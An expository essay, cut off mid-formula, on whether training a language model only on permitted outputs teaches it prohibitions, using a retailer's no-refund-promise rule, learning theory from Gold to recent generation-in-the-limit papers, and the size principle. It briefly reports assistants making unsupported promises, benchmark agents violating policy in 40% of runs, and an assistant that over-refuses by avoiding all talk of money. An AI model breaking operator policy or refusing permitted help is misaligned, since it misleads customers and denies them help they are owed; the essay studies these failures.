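# What imitating only good outputs fails to teach a model about forbidden behavior

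## Prohibitions, demonstrations and negative examples

Developers shape a language model's behavior largely by example. After pretraining the model on large amounts of general text, they train it further on a smaller collection of example conversations, and its answers come to resemble those in the collection. This method works well for teaching a model what to do. But developers also want the model to follow prohibitions, which are rules that exclude certain outputs however the prompt is worded, even when those outputs would serve the task. To teach a prohibition, they can train the model to imitate only outputs that obey it, or they can also use outputs that break it and train the model away from them.

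Suppose a retailer wants a support assistant that never promises a refund, because only its billing department may grant one. The assistant may still explain how to apply, forward a request or apologize. The retailer trains a model on several thousand good replies from its staff, none of which promises a refund. This is positive-only training, which imitates permitted outputs and never uses forbidden ones (those that break the prohibition). Then a customer writes that her parcel, a birthday present, arrived smashed, and that she only wants to hear that her money is coming back. Promising a refund would be a natural and kind answer. This makes her message a tempting prompt, meaning one for which a forbidden output would be a natural or useful answer. The retailer's collection may contain few such prompts or none.

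Such a promise can cost the company money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy, on another page of the same site, excluded applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case is not evidence about any training method.

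Policies used to test support agents also contain rules of this kind. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, bars offering compensation unless the customer asks for it, and bars compensation altogether for a regular member who flies economy without travel insurance. A gold member who complains about a cancelled flight may receive a certificate worth $100 per passenger. The same sentence can therefore be correct or forbidden, depending on facts about the customer. In the related benchmark τ-bench, an agent that violates the policy receives zero reward even if it fulfilled the customer's request, according to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025).

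### How imitation training works

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the reply so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to one. Polite replies, rude ones, ungrammatical ones and promises of refunds all have some probability, however small.

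Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given example outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, notes that SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining but leaves the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so that the model learns to produce replies and not customers' questions. A loss function is a number that measures how far a model is from what the trainer wants, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make it smaller. For a prompt *x* and an example reply *y* of *T* tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

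$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply. The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the example a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches zero.

If an example reply begins "I will look into this", a model that gives "look" a probability of 0.5 after "I will" has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Two models that both give "look" 0.9 have the same loss there, even if one divides the remaining 0.1 between "check" and "ask" while the other puts all of it on "refund", so that one in ten of its replies that start with "I will" continues with "refund". The loss on that token depends only on the probability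 of the word the staff member wrote. Raising that probability lowers the total probability of the alternatives, but the example doesn't show which alternatives would have been fine and which would have cost the retailer money.

Other examples in the training data help. If staff answered similar complaints with "check" and "ask", a model that kept its spare probability on "refund" has a higher loss on those replies, and training shifts that probability away from "refund". Imitation therefore discourages promises indirectly, but how strongly it does so on a given prompt has to be measured.

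The same pressure also acts against everything else that the staff happened not to write. The collection contains no refund promises, but it may also contain no replies in verse and no mention of the store that the retailer opened last week. Only the absence of refund promises reflects a rule, and the others are accidental. The model can't learn this difference from a permitted reply, which is an example of acceptable behavior but doesn't show its limits.

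*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) builds this gap into its tasks. A developer has to write the policy for a retailer's support agent from company records, including approved case transcripts. By design, the records contain nearly all of the rules, but only the client knows the remaining few. In one task, these include where refunds are sent.

A reply may also be acceptable because of something outside its text. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, built a support agent for a referral program and had a language model check 8,680 factual claims from human operators' past replies against the knowledge base and tool records available to the agent. It could verify 74.8% of them. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. An operator's reply can be correct because the operator has looked at a record that the agent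 cannot open, and a model that imitates the reply may learn to state such facts without any record behind them. In the retailer's case, a clerk writes "your refund went out on Monday" after reading the ledger, but a model can write the same sentence without having read it.

### Three things a model may have learned

After training, the retailer tests the assistant on a few hundred ordinary tickets, and it never promises a refund. Models that have learned quite different things could produce the same result.

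The model may give the forbidden output a low probability on familiar prompts. Testers can measure this by counting promises in a large sample of replies or by calculating the probability of particular promises.

The model may be able to recognize the forbidden output. To check this, testers show it a finished reply, such as "You'll see the money back on your card by Friday", and ask whether it breaks the policy. The reply contains neither "promise" nor "refund", so matching keywords would not be enough.

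The model may instead have acquired a rule that governs its conduct on new prompts. "Rule" here means that the model's conduct tracks the forbidden feature even when the topic, wording and pressure change. The rule need not exist as a sentence inside the model. Evidence for it has to come from an out-of-distribution test, which uses situations unlike those in the training data. Examples include the customer with the smashed birthday present, a conversation in a language that the training set lacked, and a request to draft the confirmation email that billing "will be sending anyway".

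A support model that never promises a refund on ordinary tickets has not necessarily learned that such promises are forbidden. Most of those tickets don't involve a customer who wants a refund, so a model that had not learned the prohibition would also pass, because some other reply was more likely. The model may have learned a pattern from thousands of replies that open with an apology, close with a ticket number and don't include a promise. It will follow that pattern as long as prompts look like tickets, but the test results do little to predict what it will write when they don't.

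Training on a collection of good support replies also doesn't ensure that a model can recognize a forbidden refund promise. Judging a reply is a different task from writing one, and the collection contains no examples of judging. A model might never write a promise and still fail to flag a paraphrased one. It is equally possible that a model labels refund promises correctly every time, thanks to its pretraining, and still writes one when a customer pleads.

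A test of a prohibition also has to catch models that apply it too broadly. An assistant that refuses to discuss money never promises a refund, but it also cannot help a customer who asks how to apply for one. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving several of its tasks a "safe twin". In one task, a customer's comment on a support ticket claims that the company has approved a 20% service credit, but the staff's record shows that it approved none, so the agent should report that there is no credit. In the twin, the staff did approve the credit, and an agent that refuses to report it fails. Promises that the records don't support are one of the benchmark's six classes of violation. Across all six classes, 918 of 2,304 answered runs (40%) by 19 current models contained a violation. The study tested finished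 models and did not compare training methods, so it shows that violations are common but does not establish their cause.

### Three uses of a negative example

A negative example is a forbidden output that a model is trained to avoid. The retailer could ask a clerk to write some, or could collect promises that an earlier version of the assistant produced.

The most direct way to use negative examples is to train the model to make them less likely. An unlikelihood loss penalizes the probability that a model gives to listed unwanted tokens or outputs, so training lowers that probability, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same outputs would raise it. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, list it among methods that make generative models more discerning. Training can also penalize replies that the model itself produces. Stoianov and colleagues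 trained an agent whose rules included not disclosing an inviter's bonus to the invited customer. In one version, they multiplied the reward for each reply by 0.4 + 0.6*g*, where *g* was a judge model's score for compliance with the rules, so a reply that scored zero kept 40% of the reward it would otherwise have earned.

A forbidden reply can also be paired with a permitted reply to the same prompt and marked as rejected. A contrastive loss then favors the permitted reply over the rejected one. In the older procedure, which Lambert describes in detail, developers first use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores each reply. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the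 pairs. According to Lambert, SFT pulls the model token by token toward one specific response, while both of these methods compare whole responses, and the comparisons carry information about what to avoid.

The remaining use is to include the forbidden reply, with a warning, in ordinary training text, which requires only the usual cross-entropy loss. A document might open with "The following reply breaks company policy", quote the promise, and then explain what the clerk should have written. If the promise itself counts toward the loss, training makes the model more likely to produce it after such a warning. Developers who do this are relying on the model to link the promise to the warning and keep it out of replies to actual customers.

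### Winston's near misses

In all these uses, someone must decide which forbidden outputs to include, a problem older than language models. Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's building blocks. The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another or two blocks touching, and learned by comparing the networks.

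Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the lesson in four scenes. The teacher first shows two upright blocks with a third lying across them and labels the scene an arch, and the program stores its network. In the second scene the uprights touch. The program tentatively identifies this as an arch too, since the stored arch is the closest match in its memory. The teacher labels it a non-arch, and the program marks contact between the uprights as disqualifying. The third scene is also a non-arch, because the uprights do not support the top block, and the program marks support as required. In the last scene the teacher presents an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the program widens its description to allow any prism, the smallest class in its memory that covers both shapes.

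Winston went over the same example in a 2010 lecture and called the two non-arches near misses. He told the students that a visitor from Mars who saw one arch would get a general impression but have "no idea what's really important". Each near miss differs from the arch in a single kind of relation, so the program can attribute the change of label to that relation. Two more arches, one with a red top and then one with a blue top, taught the program that color was irrelevant. In both accounts, every "must not" comes from a near miss rather than an arch.

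For a prohibition, a near miss is a forbidden output that differs from a permitted one only in the feature that makes it forbidden. The reply "I have sent your request to billing, who will decide on your refund" is permitted. Changing "decide on" to "approve" turns it into a forbidden promise. A reply that both insults the customer and promises her a refund is also forbidden, but it is a poor example for teaching the rule about promises, because the insult would explain the rejection equally well. Hamdan and Yuret, who trace the idea to Winston, use the term more loosely for plausible wrong answers. In their example, the question is which substance is a compound, the correct answer is "table salt", and the near miss is "salt water".

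It is unclear how far the parallel holds. Winston's program started with the relevant relations built in, and it drew its conclusion by changing one labelled link in a description. SFT and contrastive losses slightly adjust many parameters, with no separate step that isolates the one feature in which two replies differ. Minsky and Papert warned that even the program's result depended on the choice of examples, their order and the concepts it had already learned, and that a bad order could throw it off irreparably. The program learned to recognize arches, and Minsky and Papert thought it would not be hard to turn its description into a procedure for building them. Going from recognition to production is more doubtful for a language model, which may still write a refund promise even if it can identify one.

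The retailer therefore has to ask whether a model trained only on compliant replies has learned the prohibition or only what compliant replies look like. Imitation may be enough, for instance if the training data includes many good staff replies to prompts that invite a violation. Negative examples may do harm by making the forbidden wording more familiar to the model or by teaching it to avoid permitted replies that resemble forbidden ones.

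## What positive examples can identify in principle

Learning theorists have studied a formal version of this problem since E. Mark Gold's paper *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In Gold's model, a language is any set of strings, such as the sentences a grammar allows or the replies a retailer permits. A learner that can identify the set of permitted replies can also identify the forbidden ones, which are all the replies outside that set.

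Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the model as a game between a learner (an algorithm) and an adversary. Both have the same numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages, $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$. The adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$, and presents its strings one at a time. It can choose the order and repeat strings, but every string in $K$ must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is $K$. It identifies $K$ in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some step onward. The learner gets no feedback and doesn't have to detect when it has reached the right answer. As in positive-only training, it sees no negative examples, which here would be strings outside $K$.

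### Why a guess that is too broad survives

Suppose the retailer lets its staff offer goodwill vouchers in whole dollars, up to a ceiling that appears in no document. Let $L_n$ be the set of all replies that offer a voucher of at most $n$ dollars, and let $L_\infty$ be the set of all replies that offer a voucher of any amount. Each of these languages lies inside the next:

$$L_1 \subset L_2 \subset L_3 \subset \cdots \subset L_\infty$$

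If the true ceiling is 20 dollars, a learner that guesses 10 will discover its mistake when a reply with a 15-dollar voucher appears. But no reply will correct a guess of 50, or of no ceiling at all, because every reply the adversary presents also belongs to the broader language.

A cautious learner can always guess that the ceiling is the largest voucher it has seen so far. If there is a ceiling, it will eventually see a voucher of that amount and be right from then on. But if there is no ceiling, it will keep raising its guess forever and never name $L_\infty$.

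A cleverer learner would fail too, because no learner can identify every language in this collection. The adversary starts with replies from $L_1$ and waits for the learner to guess $L_1$. If the learner never does, the adversary presents the rest of $L_1$, and the learner fails on that language. If the learner does guess $L_1$, the adversary adds replies with 2-dollar vouchers and waits for it to guess $L_2$, and so on. A learner that makes all of these guesses is shown all of $L_\infty$ but changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on $L_\infty$. Gold used arguments of this kind to show that identification fails even for the regular languages, those that finite-state machines can recognize.

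The failure comes from the collection as a whole, not from any single language in it. The cautious learner always succeeds if $L_\infty$ is removed, and it also succeeds on any finite collection. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) recounts the method. The learner sorts the candidates so that each comes before all the larger languages that contain it, then guesses the first one that contains every string seen so far. If the only candidates are "any reply" and "any reply without a refund promise", the learner guesses the second and keeps that guess unless a refund promise appears. Imitation is enough in this case, provided the learner prefers the stricter rule.

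Even then, no fixed number of examples can guarantee success. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. The next string may have odd length, however many even-length strings the learner has seen.

Engineers run into the same problem when they infer formal rules for a system from recordings of its behavior. In their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) point out that the shortest rule consistent with a set of positive examples is simply "true", which permits everything. One solution is to limit the rule's length and find the strictest rule within that limit that fits all the examples, meaning one for which no stricter rule within the limit also fits. The preference for strictness comes from the engineer, since the recordings fit the lax rule just as well.

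### Telltale sets

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections a learner can identify from positive examples. Her condition is that every language $L_i$ in the collection has a finite telltale set $T_i \subseteq L_i$ such that no language $L_j$ in the collection satisfies

$$T_i \subseteq L_j \subsetneq L_i$$

In other words, once the learner has seen the whole telltale set, it can rule out every candidate that is strictly smaller than $L_i$. It can then guess the first language on the list that contains all the strings seen so far and whose telltale set has appeared in full. A candidate that is too broad can't fool this learner, because some string in its telltale set lies outside $K$ and will never appear. (A learner that has to be a computer program also needs a procedure that lists the telltale sets.)

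In the voucher example, one reply with a 20-dollar voucher is a telltale set for $L_{20}$, since every candidate that contains it has a ceiling of at least 20. But $L_\infty$ has no telltale set, because any finite set of replies has a largest voucher, and the language with that ceiling contains the set and is smaller than $L_\infty$.

The same thing happens to the refund prohibition if the list of candidate rules is rich enough. Suppose that for each permitted reply, the list also includes a rule that bans refund promises and that one reply. Any finite set of good replies omits some permitted reply, so the set also fits the rule that bans the omitted reply. The learner then can't tell the real prohibition from an accidental gap in the examples, such as the absence of replies in verse. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues,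 2025) notes that researchers largely regard Angluin's theorem as an impossibility result, because so few collections of candidates meet its condition.

Linguists have long disputed how much this implies about actual learners. Children learn languages from finitely many examples, and some linguists took Gold's theorem as evidence that they must have innate knowledge that keeps them from adopting a language that is too broad. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on what the theorem shows. Flammarion and colleagues point out that researchers also disagree about whether children receive negative examples. A pretrained language model doesn't start from nothing either. If pretraining has made some candidate rules far more plausible than others, the model may settle on the right one from examples that would not be enough for Gold's learner. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means the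 model must rely on something besides the permitted examples.

### Writing valid strings without naming the language

A support assistant doesn't have to state its employer's policy. It has to write replies that obey it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore changed the learner's task and left the rest of the game as it was. At each step the learner now outputs a string instead of a guess about $K$. It generates in the limit if, from some step onward, every output belongs to $K$ and is new, meaning that the adversary has not presented it yet. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, including all those in which identification is impossible. (A collection is countable if one can number its members.)

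One of their examples uses evenly spaced sequences of integers. Some start at a particular number and only go up, while others extend in both directions. By an argument like the one about vouchers, no learner can identify every such sequence. Generating new members is easy, though, because once 5 and 8 have appeared, $K$ must also contain 11, 14, 17 and so on, whichever sequence it is. The learner can output these numbers forever without finding out how far down $K$ goes.

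In general, the candidates that fit the examples may have no new string in common, so the learner can't simply wait for a string that is certain to be valid. It also can't go down the list and stick with each candidate until an example contradicts it, because it might get stuck on one that is too broad. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm looks instead for *critical* languages. A language is critical at a given step if it contains every string seen so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also does. At step $t$, the basic version of the algorithm works as follows:

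1. Take the first $t$ languages on the list and discard those that lack a string seen so far.
2. Among the rest, find the critical languages. These form a nested chain, each inside the one before.
3. Output a new string from the last language in the chain, which is the smallest.

To see why this works, suppose $K$ is $L_z$, so only finitely many candidates come before it on the list. Any of these that doesn't contain all of $K$ is ruled out once the adversary presents a string of $K$ that it lacks, which must happen eventually. After finitely many steps, all the remaining earlier candidates contain $K$, which makes $K$ critical from then on. Once $t$ has also reached $z$, the last language in the chain is either $K$ or a language inside $K$, and both are safe. The learner never determines which of the two it is using or whether it has reached this point.

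Suppose that $L_\infty$ is first on the list in the voucher example, followed by $L_1$, $L_2$ and so on. If a 20-dollar voucher appears at the start, the algorithm has not yet reached $L_{20}$, so $L_\infty$ is the only candidate left and the algorithm may offer too much. If there is a ceiling, however, the algorithm eventually stops offering more than the largest voucher it has seen, so its offers are valid from then on. If there is no ceiling, every offer is valid. A support assistant could likewise obey a prohibition by staying well within what the staff wrote, without learning where the boundary lies. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a version of their theorem in which the adversary supplies a prompt at each step and the learner has to complete it.

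### The price in breadth

Staying inside a safe subset means giving up valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan warn that their algorithm may generate from increasingly "thin" subsets of $K$. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) observe in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that the definition of success doesn't require the learner ever to produce any particular valid string, so generating from a thin subset still counts as success. The retailer could end up with an assistant that never breaks the policy but also never offers the help the policy allows in unusual cases.

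Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied learners that must also cover the full range of valid strings. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data can then fail by producing invalid strings or by leaving out part of the valid range, which is known as mode collapse. Karbasi and colleagues add that generating with this breadth is in some cases as hard as identifying the language. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) mentions a related result by Charikar and Pabbaraju, who determined exactly which collections of languages allow what they call exhaustive generation.

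The severity of the trade-off depends on how one measures breadth. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measure it as the share of $K$'s strings, listed in a fixed order, that the algorithm eventually produces. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report that on some collections this share is zero for the 2024 algorithm, even though the algorithm produces infinitely many valid strings. A newer algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei reaches a share of at least one half for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may present the other half as examples, which then no longer count as new. An algorithm can therefore avoid a share of zero without identifying $K$.

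If the list of candidate languages is finite, as it arguably is on a finite computer, exact identification is possible, but it can take far more memory than learning to write valid strings. Flammarion and colleagues studied the languages that finite-state machines with at most $s$ states can recognize. They showed that exact identification requires memory exponential in $s$. With memory only polynomial in $s$ and the size of the alphabet, their algorithm settles on a language inside $K$ that lacks only some strings of length $2s-2$ or less, though there can be exponentially many of these.

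### Detecting forbidden outputs

The retailer could leave the assistant as it is and build a second program to check it. Karbasi and colleagues asked when this is possible. In their model, $G$ is the set of everything a language model might output, and the detector can check whether any given string is in $G$. As before, an adversary presents the strings of $K$ one by one. After each string, the detector must determine whether all of $G$ lies inside $K$, and its answers must be correct from some step onward. Karbasi and colleagues call any output outside $K$ a hallucination, but the mathematics is the same if $K$ is the set of replies that a policy permits.

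They proved that such a detector exists for a collection of languages if and only if a learner can identify that collection. One direction is straightforward. If a learner can identify $K$, the detector checks a growing list of strings for any that are in $G$ but not in the learner's current guess for $K$.

The proof of the other direction turns a detector into a learner. The learner treats each candidate language as a model's output and uses the detector to check whether it stays inside $K$. The detector eventually flags every candidate that is too broad, and the examples contradict every candidate that lacks part of $K$. The first candidate on the list that survives both tests is $K$. Since identification from positive examples is usually impossible, so is detection. In the voucher example, suppose the assistant's possible replies include one with a 30-dollar voucher, and the largest voucher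 seen so far is 20 dollars. The detector can't tell whether this reply breaks the rule or the adversary just hasn't presented such a reply yet.

Detection becomes possible for all countable collections when negative examples are included. Karbasi and colleagues let the adversary present every possible string, each labeled by whether it belongs to $K$. The detector reports a problem as soon as a string labeled "invalid" is found in $G$, and otherwise reports no problem. If $G$ contains an invalid string, that string will eventually appear with its label.

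This seems to be weaker theoretical support for training with human feedback than Karbasi and colleagues suggest. Their detector never generalizes from one invalid string to another. It depends on seeing the exact string that the model might output with a label, which is possible only because every string eventually gets one. Human reviewers label a tiny fraction of possible replies, so the practical value of negative examples depends on how well a model generalizes from them to unlabeled replies. The theorem doesn't address this, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs.

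A well-chosen negative example can rule out many candidate rules if those rules are simple. In the voucher example, a permitted reply with a 20-dollar voucher and a forbidden one with a 21-dollar voucher are enough to establish the ceiling. The forbidden reply is a near miss, like those in Winston's lessons about arches. A forbidden reply with a 500-dollar voucher would only show that the ceiling is below 500 dollars.

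### Safe generation and incomplete labels

Developers usually have labels for some forbidden outputs, but far from all of them. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models a similar setting with two languages. $K$ contains the strings that the learner should imitate, and $H$ contains harmful strings. The two may overlap, so a string can be a natural answer and still be forbidden, like the refund promise that the customer with the smashed parcel hopes for. The learner's target is the safe language $K \setminus H$, the strings in $K$ that are not in $H$.

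Over time, the adversary presents every string in $K$ with the label 1 and every string in $H$ with the label 0. A string in both languages eventually appears with each label, but the label 0 may come much later than the label 1.

The labels for $H$ are negative examples, but in general they don't make the safe language identifiable. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove this using integers in place of strings. In their construction, $K$ is the set of all integers. Zero and the positive even numbers are always harmful, and in most of the candidates for $H$, so are some of the negative numbers. The learner has to find out which negative numbers are harmful.

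| Negative numbers in $H$ | Safe language |
|---|---|
| none | all negative numbers and the positive odd numbers |
| −1 | −2 and below, and the positive odd numbers |
| −1 and −2 | −3 and below, and the positive odd numbers |
| all of them | the positive odd numbers |

The adversary begins as if no negative number were harmful and waits for the learner to name the safe language in the first row. If the learner never does, the adversary changes nothing and the learner fails. If it does, the adversary labels −1 as harmful (label 0), which makes the learner's guess wrong. The adversary then waits until the learner names the language in the second row before labeling −2 as harmful, and so on. If the learner keeps up with every change, every negative number is eventually labeled harmful. The safe language is then the set of positive odd numbers, and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely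 often.

This is the voucher argument in reverse. The candidates for $H$ form a nested chain, and the learner gets no useful information about $H$ except examples that belong to it. These examples will eventually contradict a guess that too few numbers are harmful, but they will never contradict a guess that too many are.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure to an incomplete supply of negative examples, because strings outside both $K$ and $H$ never appear. That explanation doesn't quite fit their own construction, in which $K$ contains every integer and each harmful number eventually gets its label, so negative examples are missing only temporarily. The learner lacks a label that certifies a number as safe. It may see −7 with the label 1 a million times and still not know whether a 0 will follow. In the setting of Karbasi and colleagues, by contrast, each string has a single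 label that permanently settles its status.

One clerk at the retailer might flag bad replies as she notices them, while another marks every reply in a batch as good or bad. If the first clerk hasn't flagged a reply, either it is fine or she hasn't looked at it closely. A collection of forbidden outputs is therefore more informative alongside replies that someone has checked and approved under the same rule.

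Generating safe strings can also be impossible. Anastasopoulos and colleagues require the learner to output a special symbol if $K \setminus H$ is empty or finite, because the safe strings would then run out. At every stage, their adversary makes it appear that infinitely many safe strings exist, waits for the learner to produce one, and then presents more of $K$ and $H$. In the end all of $K$ lies inside $H$, so the learner should have stopped producing strings, but it never did.

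This proof relies on the possibility that no safe strings remain. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also show that a learner can generate safely if every candidate for $K$ contains infinitely many strings outside every candidate for $H$. To be cautious about both languages, the learner has to choose a small candidate for $K$ and a large one for $H$, then output strings that are in the first but not the second. The retailer is probably in this position, because infinitely many replies don't come near a refund promise, however it defines one. An assistant could therefore avoid promises without identifying the exact rule, but it would also avoid some permitted replies that resemble them. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that narrow definitions of harm are achievable and that very broad ones can make the task intractable.

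### From writing to judging

The results so far concern success or failure in the limit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on how often a model makes errors. They divide a finite set of plausible strings into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid strings and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The training data contains only valid strings, drawn from a distribution $p$. The pretrained model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate $\mathrm{err}$ is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ assigns to $\mathcal{E}$.

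They compare this rate with performance on a test that they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test strings come from the training distribution $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. To use a language model as a judge, they count a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test strings that the model misjudges in this way, then

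$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and their total probability under $p$.

The proof has one case for each kind of misjudgment. An error misjudged as valid has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, so many such errors add up to a high error rate. If instead many valid strings are misjudged as errors, then the strings below the threshold make up a large share of the training distribution. The model must give these strings a similar share of its own probability, up to the difference $\delta$. The valid strings among them can receive at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ each, or $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ in total, so the rest of that share must go to errors.

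When a model is asked for the day and month of someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term in the version of the inequality for models with prompts is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misjudges 10% of the test strings and $\delta$ is 0.02, its error rate on birthdays is at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 17%. Kalai and colleagues also expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in its training data.

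This is consistent with the theorem that a learner can avoid invalid strings. A model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because whenever $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the strings above the threshold up or down would reduce the cross-entropy loss. They stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can make a model less calibrated.

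The inequality is of limited use for a prohibition like the retailer's. It is informative when errors far outnumber valid answers, as they do for birthdays. But a customer's message usually has a vast number of acceptable replies. If there are at least as many of these as plausible refund promises, the middle term is 1 or more, so the bound is at or below zero and rules out no error rate. The inequality also gives no reason to expect many violations if the model can easily tell promises from other replies.

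### Assumptions and error rates

Gold's game and its descendants are harder for the learner than practice in some ways and easier in others. The adversary knows the learner and can arrange the examples to mislead it, whereas a retailer's staff aren't trying to mislead a model when they write their replies. If the sampling method is known, a learner can also infer something from which examples are absent. But random examples don't remove every obstacle. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results on detection carry over to a setting with random data.

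Other assumptions favor the learner. It has unlimited time and usually unlimited computing power and memory. Its list of candidate languages is certain to include the right one, and it can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. The examples contain no mistakes, and every string is either valid or invalid. Karbasi and colleagues argue that such simplifications strengthen a negative result, since a task that is impossible under ideal conditions is unlikely to be easier in the real world. The same reasoning implies that they weaken positive results, such as the theorem on generation. That theorem also gives no bound on when the errors stop, and Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite work by Arenas and colleagues showing that the number of examples needed can exceed any computable bound, even for simple classes of languages.

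"In the limit" is also an odd standard of success, because it depends only on whether errors eventually stop. A learner that produces a billion forbidden replies and then no more succeeds, while one that keeps producing one forbidden reply in every billion fails, even though a retailer would much prefer the second. An impossibility theorem means that for every learner there is some language in the collection, and some order of examples, on which that learner never settles. It doesn't mean that a learner fails often, or that it fails on the language it faces.

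Panigrahi and colleagues have begun to add error rates to the theory. They let a learner keep making errors forever, as long as errors make up no more than a given fraction of its steps in the long run. Even when that fraction is zero, errors can continue forever if they become ever rarer. This makes it possible to generate some collections that can't be generated under the original standard, although all of them are uncountable. For every higher fraction up to one, they construct a collection that a learner can generate at that error rate but no lower. These rates describe the best possible learner on a collection built to be difficult, so they can't be used to estimate how often a particular support model would promise a refund.

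## When the absence of a behavior is evidence that it is forbidden

In Gold's game an adversary can hold back any string for as long as it likes, so a learner can conclude nothing from a string's absence. A retailer's staff don't choose their replies that way, so if they answer thousands of messages, many from customers pleading for a refund, and never promise one, someone has probably told them not to. This is the best argument for positive-only training, because it shows how a learner could infer a prohibition from permitted examples alone.

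### The size principle

Suppose that the retailer's staff have ten types of reply, one of which is the refund promise, and that they would use all ten equally often if they were free to. Let $H_{10}$ be the hypothesis that all ten types are allowed, and $H_9$ the hypothesis that promises are forbidden. Suppose also that each example is a random draw from whatever is allowed. Any given permitted type then has a probability of 1/10 under $H_{10}$ and 1/9 under $H_9$. By Bayes' rule, the odds after *n* examples without a promise are

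$$\frac{P(H_9 \mid \text{examples})}{P(H_{10} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(H_9)}{P(H_{10})} \times \left(\frac{10}{9}\right)^n$$

Each example favors $H_9$ only slightly, but the effect compounds. After 22 examples, the last factor is about 10. A learner that initially assigned a 99% probability to promises being allowed would assign about 50% after 44 examples.

The size principle, named by the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, holds that among the hypotheses that fit the examples, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most support. *Learning the unlearnable* (Regier and Gahl, 2004) illustrates this with a barking dog, which fits both "only dogs bark" and "animals of all sorts bark" but supports the first more strongly.

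The principle also applies to the vouchers with an undocumented ceiling. If staff are equally likely to choose any amount up to the ceiling, ten vouchers of at most 20 dollars are $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500, times as likely under a ceiling of 20 dollars as under one of 50. Closer ceilings are harder to tell apart, and it takes about 47 such vouchers to favor a ceiling of 20 dollars over one of 21 by ten to one.

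The absence of a behavior is much weaker evidence that it is forbidden if the behavior would have been rare anyway. If unrestricted staff would promise a refund in one reply out of a thousand, $n$ examples without a promise multiply the odds of a ban by $(1000/999)^n$, which reaches ten only after about 2,300 examples. Multiplying the odds by ten takes roughly $2.3/p$ examples, where *p* is the share of replies in which unrestricted staff would promise a refund.

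### Why the training data needs tempting prompts

That share varies from one prompt to the next. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a clerk who was free to promise refunds would have promised one in answer to prompt *i*. A set of *n* replies without a promise multiplies the odds in favor of a ban by

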